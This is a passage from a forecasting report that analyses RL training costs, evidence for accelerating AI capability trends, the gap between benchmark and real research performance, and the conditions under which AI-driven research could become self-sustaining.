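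Developers now buy environments from specialist firms. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 of these companies. Some build copies of websites on which a model can practise ordering food or filling in forms. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million, but total spending on environments can be much higher. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

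The compute to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. One training run then costs $480 per task, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. At that price, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by buying a task that teaches the model less. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the calculation is reasonable if attempts are that long.

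AI can also write environments. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system that does so for about $4 each. If these were as useful as handmade ones, supply would hardly be a limit. The low price doesn't show that they are, because a useful environment has to be hard enough for the current model and have a grader that the model can't fool.

Developers' need for harder tasks may grow faster than their need for more tasks. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI estimate that the records of models' attempts are getting five times longer each year. If RL compute grows fourfold a year and the compute per token stays the same, developers can run slightly fewer attempts each year. They would then need no more tasks per run, but each task would have to take longer, even for a stronger model, and people would need more time to write and check it.

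SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* predicts that the market will supply whatever data developers want. It reports that three of the largest suppliers, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annualised revenue of at least $1 billion, and that several much newer firms have reached about $100 million. This makes a sudden shortage unlikely for programming, where work can be checked by running tests. Money is less certain to help with research taste, because even experts may not know which choice was right until they see the outcome of a long project.

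### The cost of long answers

RL also raises the cost of using a model. Ord estimates that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. The developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If progress depends on ever longer reasoning, an AI that can do a researcher's job may be too expensive to use widely.

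Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are often expensive at first, but it estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year as smaller models catch up, chips improve and models learn to reason more briefly. In April 2025, the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. By penalising long reasoning during RL, Meta trained Muse Spark to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens.

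At the rate Epoch AI measured, falling costs would take about one and a half to two years to offset a 30-fold increase. The saving may be smaller in practice because the measurement used benchmarks, on which small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well.

Some milestones limit how much compute the AI can use. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter definition of an Automated Coder, the AI has to match the company's human coders using only 5% of the company's compute. An AI that needed half of the company's compute would miss this by a factor of ten, or 12 to 17 months at Epoch AI's rate. A forecaster who considers only the highest score a model can reach, regardless of how much compute it uses, would therefore date this milestone too early.

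## One jump or a faster trend: how to read the gains of reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and they scored well above earlier models. Reinforcement learning (RL) might have raised scores once, with progress then continuing at its old pace, or it might have made progress faster ever since. These two readings lead to very different forecast dates for automated AI research, but the first few models after the change fit both.

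### How long the two readings stay alike

Public data on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) show how long it took to tell a single jump from a faster trend. Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to the non-reasoning and reasoning models that set a record on release. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. The table projects both rates from December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7.

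| Record-setting model | Released | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | Actual score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.4 | 146.7 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 146.5 | 151.6 | 150.0 (fixed by the scale) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 148.6 | 156.4 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 151.5 | 163.3 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

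In March 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that o1 was a one-time jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was almost exactly on the old pace, and its interval included both projections. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro was 6.5 points above the old-pace projection, which fell well outside the model's interval. This growing distance from the old pace is the evidence that matters. The scores' close match with the 14-point column proves little, because Epoch AI estimated that rate from these same models.

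The difference in slope affects forecast dates much more than the jump does. In September 2024, Epoch AI's two lines were 4.7 points apart, about nine months of progress at the old pace. The jump brings a forecast date forward by those nine months only once. But a target 30 points away takes five years to reach at 6 points a year and just over two years at 14.

So the data rule out a sudden jump followed by a return to the old pace, but not a one-time gain spread over several years. If RL can add 20 points in total and developers need two and a half years to scale it up, it adds 8 points a year to the old trend of 6. Until that gain runs out, it looks exactly like a lasting rise to 14 points a year.

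### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on four measures of progress. Two of the measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the doubling time is constant. The researchers built a third by combining several mathematics benchmarks, from school competitions to FrontierMath. They built the fourth from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

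To put models that took different tests on one scale, the researchers estimated how likely each model was to answer each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The researchers then fitted these curves to each measure, with *t* as time and *y* as the score:

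| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Two lines | separate *a* and *b* for reasoning models | jumps, then constant at a new rate |
| Bent line | a line that may change slope once | changes once |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises steadily |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | keeps rising |
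| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve only to models released before a cutoff, predicted the scores of later models and measured the error. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

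On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the researchers found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across these three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought both a jump in performance and a rate of improvement two to three times as fast. The conclusion held when the researchers used only record-setting models, all the main releases from three companies, or data converted to daily values. One version of the daily values prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

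This is good evidence that an acceleration took place, but weaker evidence about what form it took. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. The researchers also split the data at the arrival of reasoning models, a date they knew in hindsight but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known. None of the eight curves speeds up and later returns to its old pace, so the test didn't compare a lasting acceleration with a temporary one.

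Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate: a single line fitted the scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in RL. If that is right, RL sped up progress on what developers trained for and left progress elsewhere about the same. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

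The three measures that did accelerate depend mostly on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The three measures are also not independent evidence of acceleration, since high ECI scores seem to depend a good deal on mathematics.

### What changed in 2024

RL may explain only part of the acceleration. Within the same few months, developers also began using more computation on each answer and having models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models captures these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

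Some of the acceleration also came too early for reasoning models to have caused it. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, but only from October 2024.

The scores of non-reasoning models support the earlier date. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set the next non-reasoning record with 126.5. Over the following year the record rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The old pace of 6 points a year is therefore the average of a nearly flat year and one almost as fast as the years since.

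The flat year may be partly measurement error, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The estimate of the old pace also depends on where the data begin. Epoch AI got about 8 points a year when it extended the index back to December 2021, though it advises caution with scores from before 2023.

If ordinary models were already improving at 11 points a year, progress won't necessarily fall back to 6 points a year when the RL scale-up ends. Part of those 11 points came from GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run, and developers may also have used early versions of the new training methods in ordinary models. Even so, the gains in the year before GPT-4.5 are a reason to expect a milder slowdown than the two trend lines suggest.

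AI's help with research probably did not cause the acceleration. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Matheus Popst argues that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools became useful to researchers. He bases his dates on personal impressions, but the models of early 2024 could do little of a researcher's work.

### If the acceleration is temporary

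Popst thinks developers are scaling up methods that started from very low levels and are much more expensive to scale than earlier ones. The argument applies to METR's time horizon, which has grown about 17-fold a year on the trend since 2024, compared with three- to fourfold on the trend since 2019. If horizons grew faster because RL compute was cheap to scale at first, their growth would return to roughly the older rate once that cheap scaling ends, although models would keep the abilities they had gained.

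For a forecaster, the trend then has two stages:

time to target = *T* + (*n* − *T*/*d*₁) × *d*₂

*T* is how long the fast stage lasts, *n* is the number of doublings needed, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doubling times in the fast and slow stages. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so *n* is 7.4 for a target of 2,000 hours. If the fast stage lasts one more year, at 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 4.1 times, to about 206 hours. The remaining 3.3 doublings take 643 days at the older rate of 196 days each. The horizon would then reach 2,000 hours in November 2028, between the dates that the two constant rates give.

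| Fast stage lasts, from February 2026 | 2,000-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|
| not at all | January 2030 |
| 6 months | June 2029 |
| 12 months | November 2028 |
| 18 months | April 2028 |
| until the target | November 2027 |

Each year at the fast rate brings the forecast date forward by about 1.2 years. If two forecasters disagree only about whether the fast stage ends in August 2026 or February 2027, their dates will be about seven months apart.

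The rate after the slowdown matters about as much, and there is less evidence about it. If horizons doubled every 131 days after one fast year, which is METR's intermediate rate, the date would be April 2028. If a shortage of text had meanwhile weakened pretraining and each doubling took 250 days, it would be May 2029. Assuming a return to exactly 196 days is convenient, but that figure comes from a period when developers were quickly increasing pretraining compute and still had plenty of new text.

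Even a temporary acceleration leaves a lasting gain. Two years at 89 days per doubling produce about 4.5 more doublings than two years at 196 days. At the older rate, those extra doublings would have taken 2.4 years. Forecasters who expect a slowdown can therefore still predict an earlier date than they did in 2023.

### What the scores of 2026 favour

If the acceleration came from cheap growth in RL compute, it should have weakened by now. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, or soon would be. But the ECI shows no slowdown. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026. That is a rise of 14.9 points a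 year since GPT-5.

This is evidence against a slowdown that began in 2025, although larger pretraining runs may have made up for smaller gains from RL. That possibility matters for forecasts that extrapolate overall progress only if developers run out of other ways to make up for smaller gains from RL.

GPT-6 Astra also tests the newer trend line on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026. The line gives 165.3 for a record-setting model in early September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra came very close to the central value. However, if growth had returned to 6 points a year in June, the value would have been about 163.4, which is also inside the interval, so the result favours the faster trend only slightly.

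Over periods this short, the timing of releases can easily be mistaken for a change in trend. In Epoch AI's data, no model set a record between June and the end of August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July, scored about 2 points below the line. This may not be the expected slowdown, because the record also rose by only 0.3 points between early August and early November 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro added almost 5 points in a few weeks.

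Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch's earlier analysis but is slightly behind in the September 2026 data. A difference of a point or two between two models is therefore weak evidence.

The next records came in November. Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. The trend line for that week is at 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. If the frontier had grown at the old pace since June, it would have been at about 164.5. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks these two models at the top of the ECI, so they should score at least as high as GPT-6 Astra's 166, unless Epoch AI has revised the scale. This makes it less likely that the frontier fully returned to the old pace in June, though a single score is uncertain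 by about 3 points either way.

There is no clear sign of a second acceleration either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers why Claude Mythos Preview was so far ahead on Anthropic's own index. The lead could have come from chance, or from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating. Alternatively, models might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI might have sped up Anthropic's research.

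Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line in April, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above it in June. Both gaps are well within the uncertainty, though they would be larger if the two models' scores had not been used to fit the line. By September the best score was still less than a point above the trend. That fits a constant faster pace better than a pace that keeps increasing, but the ECI may give less weight than Anthropic's index to long programming tasks, where Todd would expect such an increase to appear first.

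### Evidence that could settle it

Results by field would help show what is driving the trend. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If mathematics is now lifting the overall index, the ECI could keep climbing at 14 points a year while the skills an Automated Coder needs improve more slowly. A forecaster would do better to fit a separate trend to software, though even that would not measure useful work directly. Hong reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including the two ECI leaders, on its own work tasks and that none met its standard for an employee.

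Another check is whether progress also sped up on tasks that developers don't target with RL, such as those in WeirdML and similar benchmarks. If it did, a general improvement in models would be the more likely cause, and the faster pace would depend less on how long RL can be scaled up. If progress on these tasks stayed on its old trend while progress on targeted tasks slowed, that would strongly support the view that the faster pace is temporary.

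METR's time horizon is the natural measure for this, preferably at an 80% success rate. At 50%, the newest models are beyond what METR's tasks can measure well, and the 80% horizon is further from that limit. It was about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. A year later, it would be about 17 hours if it doubled every 89 days, and less than 4 hours if it doubled every 196 days. A difference that large should be visible even with wide confidence intervals.

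Todd also watches revenue, because companies can't raise it by training for a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had changed its pace, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. The combined figure will be informative only once Anthropic has most of the revenue and can no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

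A new slowdown would take a while to show up in the ECI. If progress had returned to 6 points a year right after GPT-6 Astra, the best score in March 2027 would be about 169, compared with 173 on the faster trend. That 4-point gap would be only slightly larger than the uncertainty in a single score. By September 2027 the gap would be 8 points, which is hard to miss, but that is only two months before the constant 89-day trend reaches 2,000 hours.

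## Why gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to research

Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on grading a model's attempts, and much of research can't be graded quickly. It is therefore doubtful that models are improving about as fast at the rest of research as they are at programming and mathematics. A forecaster who uses test scores in those two fields to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive is assuming that they are.

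### Which parts of research a program can mark

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and mostly leave out the choice of ideas. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's finer division into six phases. The last column below gives a rough judgement of how far a program could mark the work in each phase.

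| Phase | What it includes | Can a program mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to stop, where to put chips and people | rarely, and only after months |
| Design | research ideas, plans for experiments | only whether the plan runs |
| Build | code and datasets | code with tests, yes; datasets, partly |
| Run | training runs, tests of models, hardware | mostly |
| Analyse | results of experiments, behaviour of models | calculations, yes; interpretation, no |
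| Communicate | findings, feedback, decisions | hardly at all |

In the RL setup that Khatri and colleagues used, one training step takes 768 attempts, and checking a mathematical answer takes almost no compute. If the model instead had to choose a research direction, and testing each choice took 300 GPU-hours of experiments, a single training step would take about 230,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as much as their largest complete run. The scores would also be unreliable, since a good idea can fail because of a bug and a poor one can succeed by luck.

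Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a related argument. The systems that have outperformed people by the widest margin, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained only the game. AI research takes place in a much more complicated environment, which gives a weak signal about which action helped.

Developers can get around some of this by testing an idea on a small model first, or by training on experiments whose results they already have. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This makes one part of research taste a checkable task. But someone still has to come up with the two ideas, and a small experiment can mislead if the method works differently at full scale.

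### Agents given unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the kind it was built to handle. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

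For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, access to the open web, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for GPUs. It could delegate work to other agents and request reviews from AI tools. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own.

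The agents went wrong when they had to decide what to do with their results. They tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked datasets, gave up on those ideas when the results were poor, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing a better one.

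Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on these questions, so six days was a tight limit for the agents. But the agents finished with hours to spare and left more than half of their model credit unspent, so a lack of time or money doesn't explain the result. Chance doesn't explain it well either. Although two trials at NeurIPS suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted, these graders gave very low scores and were confident in them.

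The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence of which parts of research are hard for AI than of what the best models can do now.

Other AI-written papers have done better. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues object that blind review is noisy and that developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

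Their study also suggests a way to make AI better at research. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. If AI can judge a paper better than it can write one, developers could use its judgements as rewards in RL. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

METR has also started to test judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR had models design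 new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so that result is directly relevant to an SAR. It doesn't show how fast models are improving, because their designs could get much better before any of them became useful. Some older evidence suggests that messiness matters less than one might expect. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's original study found fairly similar results for tasks of different messiness, although none of the tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper.

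### Real work at AI companies

Even in programming, good benchmark scores don't guarantee that people finish their work sooner. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%.

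METR's February 2026 follow-up suggested that AI had begun to help. With AI, developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time and new recruits in 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or did not submit the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

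AI companies have data on many more tasks, because their researchers use agents every day. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

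OpenAI's own figures are success rates for tasks of different lengths. Its November update, also called *Research acceleration*, gives the rates in the first two rows of this table. The other rows come from fitting METR's curve to those two rates, treating the tasks in one group as 2.8 hours long and those in the other as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
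| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This simple calculation gives 16 minutes, the same as Naam's estimate, but the match is partly luck. He raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The calculation also extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

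The table also helps explain why Naam thinks AI is improving much more slowly than forecasters say. He looks at the 80% horizon, which hardly grew between March and October. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four to four and a half months that the AI Futures Project assumed in April. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts that require reliable AI than for those that expect people to check the work.

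Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. Naam starts from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumes that every five points double the 80% horizon. On the METR chart he uses, Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon at four hours, which is 15 times his OpenAI figure. The Google figure is harder to interpret because Naam took it from a chart in the Gemini 4 Argon release that covers only one period and so shows no trend.

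OpenAI's data have weaknesses too. For its September post, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, so a success doesn't always mean the agent worked alone.

The November success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more rates from the same report: 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

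Checkability doesn't fully explain these rates. Code for running models is fairly easy to test, yet agents did worse at it than at answering questions. Large internal systems may be hard for agents even when a program can check the result, which matters for an Automated Coder (AC) as well as for an SAR. The low rate for building environments also suggests that AI can't yet supply many of the new tasks RL needs.

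People still provide most of the ideas. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Staff still complained that agents lacked research taste, but one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

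### Three replies

One reply to Naam is that researchers give agents harder tasks as models improve, which holds down the measured success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of ordinary tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a quarter of the tasks are hard, so overall success is 50%. If a new model raises those rates to 80% and 40%, but researchers now give agents hard tasks three quarters of the time, overall success is still 50%.

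OpenAI's September post partly supports this, since researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. But OpenAI sorted tasks by length, which removes part of the effect. The mix of tasks can also change the other way, if researchers learn what agents do well and stop giving them other tasks. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned such changes may explain part of the improvement since March. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would settle this better than records of everyday use.

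Others reply that companies have better models than the public does. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that progress is clearly accelerating only once one counts such models. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.)

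This is a good reason not to treat the tests by Kirgis and METR as the limit of what AI can do, since both used public models. It doesn't answer Naam's argument, because OpenAI's data come from the agents its own researchers use. If those agents run on better models than the public ones, their benchmark horizons should also be longer, which would widen the gap between benchmarks and real work.

The strongest reply is that AI could speed up research greatly without having good taste. Agents already beat human experts at some well-defined research problems, such as training small models faster. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving a known score. AI also need not work alone to matter. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's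 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR found that the company's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but warned that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the gain.

A simple calculation shows how far this could go:

speed-up of labour = 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

Here *c* is the share of researchers' time that goes into work AI can help with, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes that work. If coding and running experiments take 70% of the time and become ten times as fast, researchers get through 2.7 times as much work. Even if coding and experiments took no time at all, researchers would get through only 3.3 times as much. Judgement then becomes the bottleneck, which is consistent with OpenAI's expectation that the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

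A company could partly make up for poor taste by running more experiments. Lifland's estimate of the value of taste implies that a system with median taste would need roughly four times as many experiments, and four times as many chips, to learn as much as a top researcher. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Thomas Kwa assumes, it would grow fourfold in about a year and a half. So if AI reaches at least the median level, weak taste might delay the results of automated research by a year or two but not prevent them. Agents that abandon their best ideas after one small experiment are probably below that level.

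### What the gap does to a date

If real research is harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, an AI needs a longer benchmark horizon before it can do the work. The delay is easy to calculate if the gap stays constant:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A tenfold gap adds 3.3 doublings, which take 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days and 21 months if each takes 196 days. The table shows how different gaps change the earlier extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6 to a 2,000-hour horizon.

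| Gap between benchmarks and research | Extra doublings | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 3.3-fold | 1.7 | April 2028 | December 2030 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | September 2028 | November 2031 |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | February 2029 | October 2032 |

On the faster trend, even Naam's 33-fold gap delays the date by only 15 months. A gap that keeps growing would cause a longer delay, which a forecaster can allow for by extrapolating directly from the real tasks. By the calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October and would have to double 9.8 more times to reach 2,000 hours. At five months per doubling, it would get there in November 2030. At its recent pace, the 80% horizon would take decades, but two measurements are too few to support a forecast that distant.

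Some forecasts already include part of this correction. When Kokotajlo decided that an AC would need an 80% horizon of a year on METR's tasks, he was allowing for real work being harder than the benchmark. Adding another factor of ten for messiness would count some of the same difficulty twice. The AI Futures Project's coding-uplift anchor avoids the conversion from benchmark tasks to real programming, but forecasters who use it still have to guess how soon research taste will follow.

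## How far AI already speeds up its own development

Forecasts of automated research also depend on how much AI helps human researchers before it can replace them. Better AI increases research output, which in turn leads to better AI. The strength of this feedback loop is usually stated as an AI speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progresses because researchers use AI.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

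The tasks that AI can't speed up limit the gain. If AI makes 90% of a team's work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, 100 hours of work shrink to 19, so the whole job runs 5.3 times as fast.

Experiments also need chips, and faster researchers don't automatically get more of them. Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

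If labour and compute matter equally, *a* is ½, and 5.3 times as much labour gives only 2.3 times as much research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest estimating such weights from a company's budget, since each input's share of spending equals its weight if the company spends efficiently. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is one third, 5.3 times as much labour would give only 1.7 times as much research.

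Faster research speeds up only part of AI progress, because companies also improve their models by adding training compute. In Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, training compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so software provides about 63% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If a tenfold gain on 90% of researchers' work makes software progress 2.3 times as fast, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress is 1.8 times as fast.

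### When the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, if improvements get harder to find quickly enough. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified form, their condition is:

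*r* × *p* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold, or 15 points when it rises tenfold. *p* is how much one extra ECI point raises research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, *p* has to be at least 15%. From engineers' reported gains, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that *p* has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

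At 9%, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points and makes research about 50% more productive. That eventually raises efficiency by another 50%, which leads to further gains of 27%, then 15%, and so on. These gains shrink toward zero, and together with the first doubling they amount to 2.4 doublings. If the figure were 15% instead of 9%, each doubling would lead to another full doubling. AI can therefore make progress more than twice as fast without the feedback loop sustaining itself.

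The threshold is sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. With the tenfold figure, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But *r* could also be lower. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is growing faster than threefold a year. If it is growing sixfold a year while efficiency triples, *r* falls to 0.6 and the threshold rises to 25%.

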